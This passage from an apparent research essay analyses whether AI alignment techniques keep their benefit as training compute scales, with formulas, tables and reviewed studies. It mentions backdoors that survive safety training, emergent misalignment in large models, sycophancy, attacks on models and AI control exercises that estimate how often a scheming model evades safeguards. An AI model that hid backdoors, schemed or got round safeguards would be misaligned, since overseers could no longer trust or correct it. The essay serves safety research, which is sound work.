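The higher figure is harder to justify with the same example. At 100 times its original compute, the research would use as much compute as the new model. At 1,000 times, which is the figure for weight-sparse models, it would use ten times as much, unless it originally needed far less than 1% of the new model's compute. Leike's calculation also assumes that the tax doesn't grow from one generation to the next. If it did, the extra compute would compound.

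If researchers instead need to find a lasting solution only once, the percentage matters less than whether humanity can provide the total resources in time. Time is a constraint in either case, because a system that needs 100 times the compute may also take much longer to produce results. If alignment research falls behind capabilities, Leike sees slowing or pausing AI development as the alternative, which he thinks would be very difficult to coordinate.

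## Testing whether a technique keeps pace with scaling

A compute multiplier measured at one budget may not apply at another. Before relying on a technique for larger models, a developer needs to know three things:

- whether M holds as compute grows
- whether the failure rate that remains with the technique keeps falling
- whether that rate falls fast enough, given what larger models can do

A technique can succeed on one of these and fail on another.

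### How the multiplier changes with compute

Suppose failure rates follow one power law for ordinary models (b, for baseline) and another for models trained with the technique (t, for treated):

L_b = α_b C^(−β_b)

L_t = α_t C^(−β_t)

An ordinary model matches a treated model of compute C when its own compute, C_eq, satisfies

α_b C_eq^(−β_b) = α_t C^(−β_t)

Solving for C_eq and dividing by C gives the multiplier at any budget:

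M(C) = (α_b/α_t)^(1/β_b) × C^(β_t/β_b − 1)

M is constant only if the two exponents are equal. It shrinks with compute if the treated models improve more slowly than the ordinary ones, and grows if they improve faster.

In a hypothetical example, β_b is 0.10, β_t is 0.08, and M is 10 at 10^21 FLOP. The exponent on C is then 0.08/0.10 − 1 = −0.2, so each tenfold rise in compute divides M by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. After five such rises, at 10^26 FLOP, M has fallen to 1 and the technique no longer provides any gain.

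| Compute (FLOP) | Ordinary models fail | Treated models fail | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 20.0% | 15.9% | 10 |
| 10^22 | 15.9% | 13.2% | 6.3 |
| 10^24 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 2.5 |
| 10^26 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 1 |

The treated models' failure rate falls by 60% over this range. A developer who tested only treated models would see steady progress and might not notice that the technique had stopped contributing to it. Conversely, if both exponents were 0.01, M would stay at 10 at every scale, but ten times the compute would lower the failure rate by only about 2%.

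Whether the failure rate falls fast enough depends on how much work larger models do and how much harm each failure causes. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a speculative estimate for AI systems that already match top professionals. It suggests that each tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would let a developer run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, and that each copy would also be more able. The extra copies and speed alone would multiply the amount of work by 3.75, or by about 740 after five tenfold increases. If failures in the invented example are counted per unit of work, their total number would rise about 300-fold over those five increases, even though the failure rate fell by 60%. Keeping the total constant would take a β_t of about 0.57.

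As tasks get longer, a model also has to be safer at each step to keep the total risk the same. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about measurements by the AI evaluation organisation METR, the length of task that models can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year. If a model has the same small chance of doing something harmful at every step, a task with ten times as many steps carries almost ten times the risk. To offset this, the chance per step would have to fall tenfold, which takes 12.5 tenfold increases in compute if β_t = 0.08.

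### How many model sizes it takes

M shrinks quickly in the example, but the ratio of the ordinary failure rate to the treated one falls by only 4.5% for each tenfold increase in compute, a change that is easy to miss.

Two model sizes give a slope but don't show how far off it might be. With three or more, researchers can fit a line to the ratio and use the scatter around it to calculate a confidence interval for the slope. The table shows roughly what it takes to have a 50% chance of detecting the decline with 95% confidence. Its values hold if the sizes are evenly spaced over a thousandfold range of compute, failure rates are near 20% and 16%, and the only noise comes from the limited number of prompts.

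| Model sizes | Largest tolerable error in each ratio | Test prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 160,000 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 16,000 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 8,000 |
| 7 | 4.7% | 4,000 |

Five model sizes, each trained with and without the technique, are a reasonable minimum. Covering only a hundredfold range would more than double the number of prompts needed. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the noise, but differences between training runs add noise that more prompts can't remove.

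Published work mostly falls short of this. Canale reviewed how various risks change with scale and found that most comparisons cover two to five sizes within one model family. He also proves that fits to small models can underestimate the effort needed to maintain a safety target. If the total effort is a sum of several power laws, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, but a fit to small models mostly reflects the others. In his toy model, such a fit gives an exponent of 0.91, although the fastest-growing risk that developers correct has an exponent of 1.15.

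### Scale dependence in algorithmic progress

The strongest evidence against quoting a single multiplier comes from capabilities research, where Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from an algorithm as a function of compute. They found that transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTMs to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. Their two scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.067, imply that the gain grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, by the formula for M(C).

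Most of the progress they could account for came from changes whose gains grew with scale. At 2023 compute budgets, moving from LSTMs to early transformers was equivalent to multiplying compute by 352, and later switching to the Chinchilla rule multiplied it by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain. The other changes they tested gave a combined gain of less than 10-fold and barely depended on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together might give only about a 20-fold gain.

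The choice of baseline matters as much as the budget. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The series' multiplier grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. An alignment technique compared with plain pretrained models could likewise seem to improve every year without improving relative to standard post-training.

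The evidence is mixed. When Ho and colleagues let scaling exponents change over time in their statistical model, the estimated changes were very small. But their published models can't cleanly separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, but on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so their largest figures are extrapolated far beyond the models they tested.

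*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large budgets, and suggests this may be because growing budgets led researchers to look for algorithms that suit large ones. Safety research could have the opposite bias. Many of its experiments use small models, so the techniques that researchers keep may be those that work best at small scale.

### Safety techniques at several sizes

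The broadest study of this kind concerns robustness training, which teaches a model to withstand attacks by training it on examples of them. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion, mostly on classifying text. Without robustness training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, models became easier to attack over one 50-fold increase in size, and on a simple task of comparing word lengths, size made no difference. A compute multiplier for robustness training would therefore exist on only some of these tasks.

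In robustness training, larger Pythia models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach the same robustness, because each example takes more compute to process. Canale reanalysed public data on these models and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. The Pythia models were all trained on about the same amount of text, so a tenfold increase in size also means a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Defence compute as a share of pretraining compute therefore falls by about 60%.

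By that measure the defence keeps pace comfortably, but attackers can use more compute too. Howe and colleagues found that if attackers and defenders both doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often at every model size. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so very large models might be harder to attack than to defend, though this is an extrapolation from models of at most 14 billion parameters.

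Canale also ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size (an exponent of −0.05), while the effort needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew as parameter count to the power 0.48. Both grew more slowly than model size, although the exponents rose towards 1 at the largest sizes. For sycophancy the exponent was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to show whether the effort grows more slowly than model size. Backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it sees a particular trigger, were easy to train away when the trigger was known, but survived safety training at four of the five sizes when it was unknown.

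Two newer training methods look better at larger sizes mainly because the models they are compared with get worse. *EOPSA* (2026), in which a model learns safer behaviour from its own outputs, raised an average safety score from 79.6% to 99.2% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 74.0% to 99.7% on the 32-billion-parameter version. The share of unsafe results fell 24-fold on the smaller model and 96-fold on the larger, but M is undefined because the larger untreated model was less safe than the smaller one. With scores this close to 100%, a few prompts could also change those ratios.

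*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares Staged-Competence, which introduces training examples in stages, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. On unfamiliar prompts, Staged-Competence had a lower rate of harmful responses than DPO, by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. Its rate stayed between 2% and 8%, so the gap widened because DPO produced more harmful responses at larger sizes. The result is based on one training run at each size.

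In other cases the comparison models catch up. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts short reflections about safety into pretraining text. In models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, attacks always succeeded less often with this method than with safety post-training alone. But on a test of recognising unsafe text, the models with only post-training improved rapidly with size and closed much of the gap. Whether a technique appears to keep its advantage can therefore depend on which outcome a researcher measures. Similarly, among the methods for removing knowledge, filtering becomes stronger with scale while unlearning becomes weaker.

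Some apparent effects of scale come from tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a way of preventing later misalignment by training a model on extra documents between pretraining and post-training. The method was ineffective on an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, worked at 120 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion. The researchers had tuned it on the 120-billion-parameter model, and they conclude that settings chosen for one size may not suit another. A team that tunes at only one size could mistake this pattern for a multiplier that rises and then falls with scale. Tuning the technique and the baseline separately at every size avoids this problem but takes more compute.

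A ladder of small models can also miss a failure. In emergent misalignment, models trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, tend to behave badly on unrelated questions too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that this was more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, and appeared consistently only above 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training early usually prevented it, but researchers could not have measured that benefit on models too small to show the problem.

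### Converting a multiplier into time

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, ordinary models catch up with a given treated model after

t = ln M / ln g

years. This time means something only where scale improves the outcome, since otherwise ordinary models never catch up.

Estimates of g measure different things and vary widely. The times in the table are calculated from them.

| What is growing | Growth per year | M = 2 lasts | M = 10 lasts |
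|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of data and model design at 10^19 FLOP | 1.9 | 13 months | 44 months |
| Efficiency of pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1 | 6 months | 20 months |
| Effective compute | 15 | 3 months | 10 months |
| Catch-up efficiency, low estimate | 16 | 3 months | 10 months |
| Catch-up efficiency, high estimate | 60 | 2 months | 7 months |

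The slowest rate, about 1.9-fold a year, is derived from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), in which Patel and Han ran small-scale training with model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better models a gain of 3.7, and the rate assumes that the two multiply. The estimate of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1, and Redwood Research estimates 15. Redwood's figure is roughly what the separate estimates for algorithms and budgets imply, since 3 times 4.1 is about 12.

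MIRI's catch-up estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. They suit questions such as how soon a developer with a fixed budget could match a treated model without using the technique. A developer whose budget is also growing would get there sooner. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. At rates within that interval, a multiplier of 10 could last from 5 months to more than 3 years.

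Even a company with full access to its own models can get different values for algorithmic progress, depending on the amount of compute at which it compares algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new ones seem about 3 times as efficient. But if the company retrains with the new algorithms using only 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5, because some of the improvements work better at larger scale. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10-fold gains a year rely on the first method. That method suits the conversion to time as long as budgets keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, the company should use the lower figure, and a safety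 gain would last longer.

The latest data suggest that g may have changed abruptly. Cotra and Denain, writing with Cunningham for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Calculating g from those rates requires the slope of OpenAI's own scaling curve, but if that slope stayed the same, ln g rose about sevenfold and every t became about seven times shorter. A multiplier worth a year of pretraining progress at the old rate would be worth less than two months at the new one.

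That calculation may exaggerate the change. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, it makes more sense to include the delay in the average. Two years at the slow rate and six months at the fast one average about 0.05 a year, a little over twice the old rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the held-out text was small and that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens might have affected the losses. It adds that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the improvement over that period came from post-training and reasoning. For a safety outcome that depends on post-training and reasoning, a value of g based on pretraining loss would have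 been much too low.

The formula also assumes that the treated model stays fixed. A developer that keeps applying the technique to its newest models stays ahead for longer. In the invented example where M starts at 10 and shrinks, ordinary models match the original treated model after 10 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The technique still helps somewhat until effective compute has grown 100,000-fold, which takes about four years at that rate, assuming that better algorithms shrink M in the same way as extra compute.

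### Whether scaling overtakes fixed gains

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods exploiting growing compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Applied to alignment, this suggests that a technique with a fixed gain only delivers an improvement sooner than scaling would. If M = 5 and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, scaling alone would deliver the same improvement in about seven months.

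*The Sweet Lesson* concludes that safety methods should improve with compute. One example is debate, in which AI assistants argue against each other. A longer, deeper debate should give more confidence that the assistants are being honest. Another example is AI control, in which one team tries to get harmful actions past another team's safeguards. Running this contest for longer should give a more reliable estimate of how often a scheming model would succeed. The essay adds that extra compute helps only if the result a method approaches in the limit is safe, and that theory is needed to work out whether it is.

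Training on human feedback is an example of why the limit matters. In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, too much training against a reward model made the summaries worse. One reader of the essay points out that larger reward models reduce this problem. So extra compute improves the method if it goes into a better reward model, but not if it only goes into more and more training against the same one.

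In terms of M(C), the essay's requirement is that β_t be at least as large as β_b. With exponents of 0.12 for the treated models and 0.10 for the ordinary ones, a multiplier of 10 would grow by a factor of about 1.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. A technique with a constant M is still useful if developers apply it to each new model, because it saves the same proportion of compute every time, and that saving is worth more money as budgets grow.

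A more basic reply is that scale may never supply some safety properties. Held and colleagues found that most risky tendencies stayed flat or grew during ordinary pretraining. Among finished models, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and safety, and larger models were more vulnerable to attack in most of the open model families it tested. *aiXamine* (2026) compared finished models of different sizes within the same families and concluded that safety depended mainly on how developers had aligned them. It also found signs that a model has to reach a certain size before it can learn complex safety behaviour, so scale may be necessary but not sufficient for some properties.

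The bitter-lesson argument is much weaker for outcomes like these, because scaling doesn't improve them and so can't overtake a technique that does. It remains convincing for outcomes that behave like capabilities, such as avoiding common misconceptions. *The Sweet Lesson* acknowledges the distinction in a footnote, which cites Ren and colleagues' advice to work on problems that scaling does not already solve and says that the essay is about what solutions to those problems should look like. A technique for such a problem still has to work on larger models, even if the baseline doesn't improve with scale. Staged-Competence, whose harm rate stays between 2% and 8%, would keep its lead over DPO indefinitely if the trends continued, but a model that did ten times as much work would still cause about ten times as much harm.
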